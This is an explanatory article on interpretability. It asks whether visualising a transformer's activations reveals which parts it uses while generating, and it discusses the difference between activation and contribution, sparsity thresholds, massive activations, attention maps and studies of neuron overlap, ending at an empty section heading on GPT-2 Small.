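# Can displaying a neural network's activations show which parts it uses while generating?

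## What it means for part of a network to be in use

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts and then leaves fixed. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the network combines its weights with the text to compute each word of the answer, producing many intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record every activation and display them all on a screen.

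A display of activations can be complete, and trained networks do show structure in it, but it does not show what effect each activation has. A weakly active unit can determine the next word while a strongly active one has no effect on it.

The structure is real and, in places, strong. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with about 32 billion weights. The researchers overwrote the activations of selected neurons with the values those neurons take on a different input. Overwriting the neurons associated with language tasks cut accuracy on those tasks by about 20 percentage points, and accuracy in other domains by less than one point. The researchers also reassigned tasks to domains at random 10,000 times, and these random groupings almost never produced such a lopsided result. A network that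 sent its inputs through arbitrary neurons would not behave like this. But the researchers found this by interfering with the network, and looking at its activations would not have been enough.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current chatbots use a design called the transformer. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces of about a word or less. At each token position, it keeps a running vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

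The layers of the network work on this vector in turn. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. Because every layer only adds, the stream at any depth is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as

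stream after layer ℓ = token embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionℓ + MLPℓ),

where the token embedding is the vector that the model starts from at that position. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) This sum is what makes it sensible to ask how much any one part contributed.

Two kinds of component add to the stream. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions. It gives each position up to the current one a weight, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current position's stream. The weights always sum to one, so a head has no off state. Even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant, the head must assign weight to some position, and a picture of attention will show that weight.

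An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector h by a matrix of input weights W₁, passes each of the resulting numbers through a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by a matrix of output weights W₂:

MLP output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

with b₁ and b₂ as fixed offsets. Each number that comes out of σ is the activation of one neuron. In the original transformer σ was ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone.

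A neuron has input weights, which determine when it becomes active, and output weights, which determine what it then adds to the stream. The layer's output is the sum, over all its neurons, of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its activation, as *NEAT* (2025) also writes it. A display of activations shows the effect of the input weights but omits the output weights. Most of what can go wrong in reading such a display comes from this omission.

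Another reason displays tend to show neurons rather than the residual stream is that the function σ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron a meaningful unit of the computation. Nothing comparable singles out the entries of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices around it to match, and get exactly the same behaviour from the model. A bright spot at entry 1,207 of the stream therefore means very little by itself.

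### One token at a time

A language model ordinarily generates one new token per forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and holds a fixed vector of weights for each token. After the last layer, the model compares the stream vector at the final position with each of these vectors to give every token a raw score, which it converts into a probability. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token, often by a random draw from those probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process with the longer input.

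Generating a 300-token answer takes about 300 forward passes, each of which produces its own set of activations. The weights are the same in every pass, but the activations change because the text has changed.

The intended randomness comes from the random draw, which happens after the forward pass. Until then, the input almost fully determines the computation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows a graphics chip multiplying the same two large matrices a thousand times and producing a result identical to the last bit each time. A language model's forward pass is repeatable in the same sense.

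In practice, the same request to the same service can give different answers even when the decoder always takes the most probable token. According to Thinking Machines, the main reason is that commercial servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with the load. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change the result because computers round off long numbers. With ordinary machine arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that answers vary with the batch size and with the type and number of chips, and that using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the more common 16-bit formats largely removes this variation.

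These are rounding differences, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. After that, the text, and so the activations, will diverge. This does not mean that signals take a random route through the network. Someone who runs the same prompt twice on the same machine, with the same settings, should see the same display for the first token. If the displays differ later, the most likely cause is that the decoder drew a different token and the network is now processing a different text.

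### Active, contributing, necessary

If "in use" means that the computer does arithmetic with a part of the network, then nearly every weight in an ordinary, "dense" transformer is in use on every forward pass. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives a figure of about two operations per weight per token, in effect one multiplication and one addition, and JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the same figure. A model with 7 billion weights therefore does roughly 14 billion operations for each token, whatever the token is. Mixture-of-experts models do leave many weights idle, because a small router sends each token through only some of several parallel MLPs. But in a dense model, a display of activations can't separate the parts in use from the rest under this definition, because practically every part is always in use.

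People tend to conflate three definitions of "in use". A unit is *active* if its activation is more than negligible, *contributing* if part of the output is due to it, and *necessary* if removing it changes the output.

Take a layer with four hidden neurons and a single output number. The output is the sum of each activation times the matching output weight:

5×0 + 1×3 + 4×2 + 4×(−2) = 0 + 3 + 8 − 8 = 3.

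| Neuron | Activation | Output weight | Contribution | Output without this neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | −5 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | −8 | 11 |

A display of activations would show neuron 1 as the brightest, but neuron 1 contributes nothing because its output weight is zero. The output would be 3 whether neuron 1's activation was 5 or 5,000. Neuron 2 is the dimmest of the four and contributes 3. Neurons 3 and 4 look identical on the display, but one adds 8 to the output and the other subtracts 8.

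Whether a neuron is necessary can depend on which other neurons remain. Removing neuron 3 alone changes the output from 3 to −5, so it looks indispensable. Removing neuron 4 alone also changes the output substantially. But removing both leaves the output at 3, so testing neurons one at a time would not show that the pair is dispensable.

Whether a part is in use also depends on what counts as the output. Suppose the network answers "yes" when the number is above zero and "no" when it is below. Without neuron 4, the number rises from 3 to 11 and the answer is still "yes". Without neuron 3, the answer changes to "no". Both neurons are necessary for the number, but only neuron 3 is necessary for the answer.

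The same arithmetic applies in a real transformer, with longer lists. Each neuron has a vector of output weights. Its direct contribution to the score of a candidate token such as "Paris" is its activation multiplied by the degree to which that vector lines up with the fixed vector for "Paris", apart from rescaling by layer normalisation. A neuron like number 1 has an output vector at right angles to the vector for "Paris", so it contributes nothing directly to that score. It may still affect the score for "London" substantially. It may also affect "Paris" indirectly, because every later layer takes its input from the same stream and may respond to what the neuron added. Saying that a neuron "contributes nothing" therefore means only that it contributes nothing to a particular output by a particular route.

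Even the first sense, active, is not always clear-cut. With ReLU, many activations are exactly zero, and a neuron at zero adds nothing to the stream for that token. Many newer models use smoother functions, such as SwiGLU in Meta's Llama 3, which seldom give an exact zero. Whoever makes the display then has to choose a cut-off below which a neuron counts as inactive, and the picture will depend on that choice.

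Activations and contributions also differ in real networks. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in ResNet-50, an image classifier, over 50,000 photographs. At every layer examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels (groups of units that look for the same pattern in different parts of the image) than the activations were, so much of the activity had little to do with the classification. Activations in this network are never negative, but contributions can have either sign. A very active unit may therefore be working against the network's answer, as neuron 4 does in the toy example, and its activation alone doesn't show this. The proportions may well differ in a language model, but the reasoning about signs and output weights still applies.

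Cancelling pairs like neurons 3 and 4 may exist in language models too. Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights. Such a neuron responds to something in the residual stream and adds its negative, which would erase it. They offered this only as a hint, but erasing would plausibly be useful because space in the stream is scarce. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the entries of the stream by about a hundred to one.

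The opposite arrangement, in which many neurons do the same job, makes necessity at least as hard to test. Describing it requires a unit larger than the neuron. A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations, a particular pattern across many neurons or stream entries, that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Both notions exist largely because single neurons are hard to interpret, since many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

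*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a clear case of such sharing, in a language model with explicit logical operations built into its MLP layers. One readable unit distinguished function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Cutting off that unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount, so the unit was idle by the test of necessity. The researchers then removed the whole direction that separates function words from content words, which takes the feature away from every unit that carries it. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size, and the damage fell mainly on function words. The paper describes this as "redundancy, not irrelevance". The architecture is unusual, so the figure of 148 may not hold for ordinary transformers. Still, the case shows that a unit's activity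 can be good evidence that a model is using a distinction at that moment, but poor evidence that it needs that particular unit to do so.

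## Recording and displaying activations while a model generates

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can record its activations with a short program. The standard tool is a *hook*, a small function that the programmer attaches to one part of the network. Each time that part computes an output, the software passes it to the hook, which saves a copy. *Capture Activations and Attention Maps using PyTorch Hooks* does this for an image-recognition transformer in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. For language models, the TransformerLens library comes with hooks already attached. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a viewer that uses TransformerLens to collect the residual stream before and after each block, the attention weights, and the neurons' values before and after the nonlinear function.

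A basic display takes five steps:

1. Attach a hook to every MLP layer, at the point where the neurons' activations meet the output weights.
2. Run the model on the prompt. The first forward pass handles all the prompt's tokens together and gives a set of activations for each.
3. Store the activations for each new token in the same way until the answer ends.
4. Choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as active, and a scale that turns activations into brightness.
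5. Draw a grid with a column for each token and a row for each neuron.

The activations in a token's column come from the pass that takes in that token and predicts the next one, so it is easy to look at the wrong column. If the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the last activations before "Paris" are in the column for "is", and the column for "Paris" shows the activations from predicting the token after it.

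The amount of data is manageable. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons in each, or 458,752 activations per token. At two bytes each, that is about 0.9 MB per token, so a 300-token answer takes about 275 MB and a 10,000-token answer about 9 GB. Attention maps grow faster. Each head has a weight for every pair of positions, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the data.

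With one pixel per neuron, a token's activations would fill about a twentieth of a 4K monitor. Displaying the model's eight billion weights the same way would take nearly a thousand monitors, and the picture would be the same for every token because the weights don't change. About 5.6 billion of those weights belong to the MLP neurons, with 12,288 per neuron. Showing which of them matter for a given answer requires a calculation that combines weights with activations.

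### Choosing what counts as active

How dark the picture looks depends heavily on the model's nonlinear function. ReLU gives exact zeros, but most current models use SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted design of its kind, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU layer computes

MLP output = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For z = −5, ReLU gives 0 and SiLU gives about −0.03. For z = −1, SiLU gives about −0.27. A display that counts every non-zero value as active will therefore show practically the whole network lit up.

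With SwiGLU, the programmer can also choose whether to display each neuron's gate value, its "up" value, or their product. The product is the natural choice because it multiplies the neuron's output weights. A neuron with a gate value of 6 and an up value of 0.01 would look bright on a display of gate values, although their product is only 0.06.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, compare three rules for selecting large activations. *Top-k* keeps a fixed number of activations. *Top-p* keeps the largest ones until their absolute values add up to a chosen fraction of the total. *Max-p* keeps everything above a chosen fraction of the maximum. The table applies these rules and a fixed cut-off to five made-up activations, then to the same five with one extreme value.

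| Rule | Number active among 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Number active among 1,000, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off: above 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Top-k: the three largest | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p: 80% of the total | 3 | 1 |
| Max-p: at least 20% of the maximum | 4 | 1 |

Four of the five neurons have the same activations in both cases, but top-p and max-p count all four as active in the first case and inactive in the second. A fixed cut-off avoids this, though a cut-off that suits one layer may not suit another if their activations differ in scale. Top-k always reports the same number of active neurons, so it can't show whether one token used more of the network than another.

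### How much of the network is active

*Activation sparsity* is the share of activations that are zero, or close enough to zero to ignore. It is easy to measure in ReLU models. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Nemotron-H-8B, whose MLP layers use the square of ReLU, and found that on average 92.7% of its activations were zero, with a minimum of 91.8% across 256 batches of text. They also followed a model with 162 million weights through training, and its share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82%. The starting figure is about what chance would produce, since random weights give positive and negative sums about equally often. A display showing that half of a ReLU network's activations are zero is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything.

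Training can push sparsity further. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) combined ReLU with a small penalty on the size of activations, which made more than 99% of them zero with a negligible effect on performance. The maximum number of active neurons for a token was often orders of magnitude above the average. A display of such a model would show mostly dark columns and an occasional bright one.

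The activation function alone can make this much difference. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion weights had no real sparsity with SiLU but about 80% zeros after a switch to ReLU during fine-tuning, although it then performed poorly. Differences between pictures of Nemotron and Llama may therefore come mainly from their activation functions.

For models without exact zeros, Szatkowski and colleagues measured what they call critical sparsity. They set the smallest activations in every layer to zero and looked for the largest share that a model could lose while keeping at least 99% of its accuracy, averaged over nine language tasks. For the product of gate and up values, the results were:

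| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 84% |

In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, roughly 238,000 of the 458,752 neurons, or about 52%, could be removed on a typical token. Removing gate values instead of products lowered the share to 28%. The share also varied between tasks, and larger models generally tolerated more removal.

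The 52% depends on the tasks, the rule and the choice of 1% as an acceptable loss, so I would not read it as the share of the network that is "not in use".

 

The result makes brightness somewhat useful for judging which neurons matter, because the dimmest ones were mostly dispensable as a group. But a particular dim neuron may still have mattered for a particular answer, and an average over thousands of questions would not reveal that.

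Some rows of the grid may stay dark whatever the text. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) studied OPT, an older family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. They ran a large, varied collection of text through the models and recorded only whether each neuron was active. Many neurons in the early layers never were, and the larger models had more of these "dead" neurons. They also found neurons that were active only at the first few token positions. A display of one short prompt can't distinguish a dead neuron from one that responds to something the prompt doesn't contain.

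Many of the live neurons in the early layers responded to a particular token or short phrase. Voita and colleagues found that these neurons' updates also removed information about that same token from the residual stream, the kind of erasing that Elhage and colleagues had suspected. A bright neuron can therefore indicate information that the model is deleting.

### Massive activations and the colour scale

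Real models also produce extreme values like the one in the table of rules. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a very small number of activations can be as much as 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these occur in two fixed entries of the residual stream, numbers 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay largely constant whatever the input.

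These bright spots mostly mark a position in the text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put each item in the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B at the start of a text, and 99.8% of them produced massive activations there. The same items rarely did so at later positions. They also found that one or two early blocks add these huge values to the stream, where the values persist because each layer only adds to it. One or a few late blocks then largely cancel them by adding nearly equal values of the opposite sign.

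Massive activations can hide ordinary ones on a linear colour scale. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model whose largest activation was 3,818. With 256 shades of grey, each shade would span about 15 units, so nearly all ordinary activations would look black. Displays of MLP neurons have the same problem. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found massive values among the hidden neurons of the second layer of LLaMA3.2-3B, before they reached the residual stream.

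There are several remedies, each with a cost:

- Leaving out the first token removes many of the spikes, but not those at full stops and line breaks.
- Capping the scale, for example at the 99th percentile, makes ordinary activations visible but hides how extreme the largest are.
- A logarithmic scale keeps both in view but makes a tenfold difference look small.
- Dividing each neuron's activation by its own usual maximum shows when the neuron is unusually active. It also makes a neuron that never exceeds 0.01 look as bright as one that reaches 100.

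The brightest spots may still be important. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as indispensable to the models that have them, and say they work like fixed offsets. But a model can learn to do without them. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation step after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better.

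### Attention maps

An attention map is a grid in which each row shows how one head distributes its weight over the current and earlier tokens. In many heads, the most prominent feature is a bright stripe over the first token. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink* because it receives a large share of the attention whether or not it is relevant to the rest of the text.

Sinks often occur at the same tokens as massive activations, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how the two are connected. Before each attention block, the model rescales the stream vector. If a few entries are enormous, rescaling shrinks all the others to almost nothing, so every token with massive activations ends up with nearly the same vector. Some heads attend to this recognisable vector by default. When the researchers changed the normalisation to suppress the massive activations, the sinks remained,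 but adding a gate that could scale attention outputs according to the current token made them much rarer. This fits the idea that sinks compensate for heads having no direct way to turn off their output.

A bright stripe over the first token in an attention map is poor evidence that the first word influenced the answer, because what a head adds to the residual stream depends on both the attention weight and the vector it multiplies. If a head gives weight 0.9 to a vector of length 0.1 and weight 0.1 to a vector of length 5, the contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with a ninth of the attention contributes more than five times as much.

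By 2019, researchers were disputing whether attention weights explain a network's outputs. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied an older kind of network, training recurrent networks with an attention layer to classify texts and answer questions. They compared the attention on each word with other measures of its importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed the word, and often found only a weak correlation. They also shuffled the attention weights and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals. In many cases, the prediction barely changed. This can easily happen, for example when two words supply the same vector, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same sum as weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

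Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each input and kept the rest of the network fixed, so there might be no trained model that would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They then supplied the weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation, and the original weights helped it more than the substitutes did. They also gave every word equal attention and found that accuracy barely fell on some of the datasets, which makes those datasets a poor test of whether attention explains a model's predictions.

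The two sides partly disagreed about what an explanation is. Attention weights fail if an explanation must give the only account of the output, but they may still carry real information about how the model did the task. They are also harder to interpret in a transformer because, after the first few layers, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions. Attention to the word "France" may therefore be picking up information from elsewhere in the sentence.

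### What three tools draw

*MAV* (attentionmech, 2025) is a viewer that runs in a terminal and updates as the model generates. It shows the probabilities of the candidate tokens and, according to its documentation, two summaries of each layer: the L2 norm of the MLP activations (the square root of the sum of their squares) and the entropy of the attention, which measures how widely the attention is spread. Transformer Lab's *Model Activations* offers a similar view that steps through the answer token by token.

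For Llama-3-8B, the norm reduces each token's MLP activity to 32 numbers, one per layer, so it can't show which neurons were active. Two entirely different sets of active neurons can produce the same norm, and a single neuron can dominate it. If all 14,336 neurons in a layer have an activation of 1, the norm is about 120, and raising one of them to 1,000 increases the norm to about 1,007. Low values in the entropy display are also ambiguous, because they can come from sharp relationships between tokens, as the documentation suggests, or from a head that puts nearly all its attention on a sink.

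Neuronpedia, an open-source website, has a page for each unit. The page shows the texts on which the unit was most active, the output tokens it promotes most and how often it is active, and visitors can test the unit on their own text. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announces a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, and the site also has many learned features. *announcing neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* describes a search that runs a visitor's text through a model and lists the matching units, most active first. Unlike MAV, this search identifies individual units. But because it ranks them by activation, a neuron like number 1 in the toy example, which has an activation of 5, would rank first despite its output weight of zero.

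The LM Transparency Tool ranks neurons by their estimated contribution. It draws a graph of the attention connections and MLP layers that mattered most for one prediction, and users can click a layer to see its top contributing neurons. It also shows a contribution map beside each attention head's attention map because, according to Tufanov and colleagues, attention weights "might not reflect influences properly".

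In one example, a small OPT model completes a sentence about a war that began in 1732. The tool shows the MLP layer in block 10 promoting numbers greater than 32, which makes the end year later than the start year. MAV could show only how strongly that layer was active. But the contributions the tool reports are estimates. The user also sets the importance threshold, and a lower threshold gives a denser graph of the same forward pass.

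## Testing whether an activation pattern is stable or random

Testing whether an activation pattern is stable requires at least two recordings and a count of the neurons active in both. Researchers who make such counts generally find far more overlap than random selection would produce. However, much of this overlap can come from neurons that are active on nearly every input, and some from words the texts share.

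### Comparing overlap with chance

The usual measure is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of neurons active in both recordings divided by the number active in at least one. It is 1 if the same neurons are active in both and 0 if the recordings share none. Two runs of one prompt on the same machine should give 1, since a forward pass is repeatable. The informative comparisons are between different tokens, prompts, paraphrases or topics.

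Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons, of which 1,000 are active in each of two recordings. If the active neurons were selected at random, each of the 1,000 in the first recording would have a one in ten chance of being active in the second, so the recordings would share about 100. Together they would cover 1,000 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,900 neurons, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 100/1,900, or about 0.05. The overlap would usually fall between 80 and 120 neurons, so even 150 would be strong evidence against purely random selection.

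If instead 500 neurons are active for every text and the other 500 are chosen at random from the remaining 9,500, two recordings will share about 26 of the random neurons (500 × 500/9,500). That makes about 526 shared neurons in total, and a similarity of 526/1,474, or 0.36. This is about seven times the first figure, although the text still has no influence on which neurons are active.

| Active neurons, out of 10,000 | Expected number shared | Jaccard similarity |
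|---|---|---|
| 1,000, all random | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1,000, of which 500 always active | 526 | 0.36 |
| 5,000, all random | 2,500 | 0.33 |
| 9,000, all random | 8,100 | 0.82 |

The last two rows show that similarity also rises with the number of active neurons. That number depends on the threshold, so a Jaccard similarity means little without the set sizes.

A better baseline accounts for how often each neuron is active. A neuron that is active on a fraction p of inputs will be active on both of two unrelated inputs with probability p². Adding up p² over all the neurons gives the expected number of shared neurons. For the network with 500 always-active neurons, this sum is 526, the same as the measured overlap, so the activity rates fully explain the overlap. If the measured overlap were 700, about 174 shared neurons would remain unexplained.

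Other comparisons help to find the source of an excess:

- Pairs of unrelated texts show how much overlap any two inputs have. Always-active neurons raise this figure as much as they raise the overlap between related texts, so only the difference between the two is evidence of a response to the content.
- Text with its words in random order shows whether the overlap depends on grammar and meaning or only on the words.
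- An untrained network of the same design shows whether the overlap comes from training.

A test of paraphrases could use 50 questions with four wordings each, and compare how much the activation patterns overlap between wordings of the same question and between different questions. Paraphrases often share words, so the test should also include pairs like "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which share words but differ in meaning. If the patterns for those pairs overlap as much as the patterns for real paraphrases, the result is weak evidence that the overlap reflects meaning. Randomly reassigning the wordings to questions thousands of times, as the Qwen2.5 study did with its tasks, then shows how often chance would give an equally large difference.

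### Reuse of neurons within one text

In *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, Dong, Chen and Chi (2024) found that the neurons with relatively large activations tend to be the same ones throughout a text. They call this *flocking*. They rescaled each token's activations to a common overall size and drew them as a heatmap. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the prominent neurons formed long stripes across the tokens.

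They also checked whether the same stripes appear for every text. For each sample of Wikipedia text, they ranked the neurons by how strongly they activated over the whole sample, then compared the top-ranked sets across samples. In the vast majority of layers, the sets had little in common unless they were large. Always-active neurons therefore can't be the main cause of the stripes, because they would have made the sets similar.

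Flocking doesn't require meaningful text. Dong and colleagues gave Gemma 7B an ordinary passage, the same passage with its tokens shuffled, and a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The stripes appeared in all three cases, "perhaps even more consistently" in the shuffled and random ones. The comparison is visual and shows a single layer, but it still means that stripes in a display are poor evidence that the model is following a topic.

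Dong and colleagues then used flocking in a method called GRIFFIN, which selects half of the neurons in each MLP layer based on their activity on the prompt and writes the answer using only those. The table gives Rouge-1 scores for summaries of news articles, which measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| How the half was chosen | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons kept | 27.15 | 26.86 |
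| From activity on each text's own prompt | 24.75 | 25.86 |
| From activity across the whole dataset | 23.28 | 22.48 |
| From the size of the neurons' input weights | 9.71 | 1.49 |

Activity is clearly a better guide than weight size to which neurons are useful. Choosing neurons separately for each text also scores higher than using the same half for every text, so some of the pattern is specific to the text. But using the same half still preserves most of the score, which suggests that many of the useful neurons help with news summaries in general.

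An earlier system, *PowerInfer* (2023), relied on neurons that are often active whatever the task. It recorded activations on tests of knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning, and found that the 20% of neurons active most often overlapped by more than 90% between tasks. Random rankings would overlap by 20%. The toy network with 500 always-active neurons would also produce high overlap, so the result shows stable firing rates but gives little evidence of how the network responds to a particular text. *PowerInfer* describes the pattern as an intrinsic property of the model architecture, but agreement between tasks could also come from training. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with an untrained network.

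Later work found that the set of frequently active neurons is less fixed than this suggests. According to *Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone* (2025), about 52% of the neurons initially classed as "hot" in LLaMA2-70B varied in activity while the model was running, and a fixed division into hot and cold neurons made the system 1.63 times slower than it would be with the best possible division. Adjacent tokens had more similar active sets than distant tokens did. *CoreInfer* (2024) reports stable groups of "core neurons", including in Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't use ReLU.

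*Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone* also reports that in LLaMA-13B, when neuron 6 of layer 30 is active, neurons 0 and 5 of layer 31 are each active more than 90% of the time. Whether this shows a connection depends on their base rates. It would be striking if those two neurons were usually silent, but neurons that are active on 90% of all tokens would produce the same pattern without any connection to neuron 6.

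### Several answers to one question

Because the decoder picks tokens at random, a model can write many different answers to the same question. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this to compare active sets for the same prompt. They had Qwen3-4B-Think write 64 answers to each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, collected the neurons active at any point in each answer, and calculated the Jaccard similarity between the neuron sets for every pair of answers.

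Their definition of "active" is closer to what the first section called contributing. They score each neuron by multiplying its gate value by how much its output weights favour the token the model wrote, then keep about 500 of the highest scores for each token. The published formula omits the neuron's "up" value, which can be close to zero or negative, so the score is only a rough estimate of the contribution.

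The answers formed clusters, with wrong answers more often at the edges. Correct answers also used fewer distinct neurons. Longer answers can use more neurons over time, but the difference remained when the researchers compared answers after the same number of tokens.

They then used these patterns to choose one of the 64 answers without knowing which were right. On 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, an average of 74.6% of the answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 85.0% when they chose the answer whose neurons agreed best with those of its nearest neighbours, and also when they chose the answer with the fewest active neurons. A majority vote on the final answers did slightly better, at 86.7%. The vote had a larger lead with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scoring 66.7%, compared with 55.0% for neuron agreement and 61.7% for the fewest active neurons.

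Choosing the answer that activated the fewest neurons was less reliable for programming. On the HumanEval coding test, it lowered Qwen3-4B-Think's score from an average of 96.0% to 92.7%, so a small set of active neurons is not a general sign of a correct answer.

The clusters are evidence of structure, but Chen, Wang and colleagues report no shuffled baseline for the overlap. Two answers that take the same approach to a problem will contain many of the same words and equations, and they may activate the same neurons simply because their texts are similar. One could test this by comparing pairs of answers with equally similar texts and checking whether pairs of correct answers still share more neurons.

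### Neurons linked to particular languages

Languages make a convenient test because the same sentence can be written in many of them. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are active mainly for one or a few of 21 languages. They calculated how often each neuron was active in each language, and then the entropy of those rates, which is low when the activity is concentrated in few languages. The entropy would be ln 21, or 3.04, for a neuron equally active in all 21 languages, and ln 2, or 0.69, for a neuron active only in Swedish and Danish, and equally often in both.

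The researchers removed neurons that were seldom active in any language, then kept the 1% with the lowest entropy. This also excluded always-active neurons, which have high entropy. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, 76.3% of the Swedish set and 74.7% of the Danish set. Those percentages imply sets of about 380 and 388 neurons and a Jaccard similarity of 0.61. If the 1% is about 4,600 neurons, two sets of those sizes drawn from it at random would share about 32 neurons, for a similarity of 0.04.

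So the overlap is far above chance, but the neurons could be responding to either the language or its spelling. Swedish and Danish share an alphabet and many words, and Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan, which have their own scripts, shared few neurons with languages written in the Latin alphabet.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by changing one property of the text at a time. The first test used sentences from languages such as Hindi and Chinese, rewritten in Latin letters. In Llama-3.2-1B, the neurons linked to the rewritten text overlapped little with those linked to the original (Jaccard similarity was typically below 0.3) and hardly at all with those linked to English (near zero). Failure to understand the rewritten text doesn't seem to explain this, because larger models showed the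 same separation even though they could translate that text fairly well.

Then they kept the words and script but shuffled the word order within each sentence. Most of the language-linked neurons stayed the same, with similarities often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. This suggests that these neurons respond more to tokens than to syntax. It doesn't show that the model ignores word order, because the selection method favours neurons that distinguish one language from another. A neuron that responded to the subject of a sentence in every language would have high entropy, so the method would exclude it.

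Verma and colleagues also removed the neurons that survived shuffling and measured the effect on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. For Hindi, perplexity rose to 2.79 times its normal value, compared with 1.06 times when they removed a matching number of random neurons and 1.08 times when they removed the neurons that had appeared only for unshuffled Hindi. The model's predictions therefore depended more on the stable neurons. The effect for English was much smaller, at 1.12 times.

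Other neurons seem to matter in every language. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 models and six languages, and counted a neuron as active only if removing it changed the model's output by more than a set amount. It defines a neuron as a single row or column of any weight matrix, which is broader than the definition used here. About 0.3% of neurons were active in all six languages, and for each language a similar share were active in it but not in all six. If a random 0.6% were active for each language, practically none would be active in all six.

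Within each model family, later generations had a larger proportion of shared neurons and did better on multilingual tests. Chen, Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of abstract thought. But some neurons may be needed to produce any text at all, and these would be shared by all six languages even if they had nothing to do with abstraction. As a control, the paper removed equal numbers of random neurons, which barely changed the models' predictions. This shows that the shared neurons are important, but not what they do.

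### A test case: the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small

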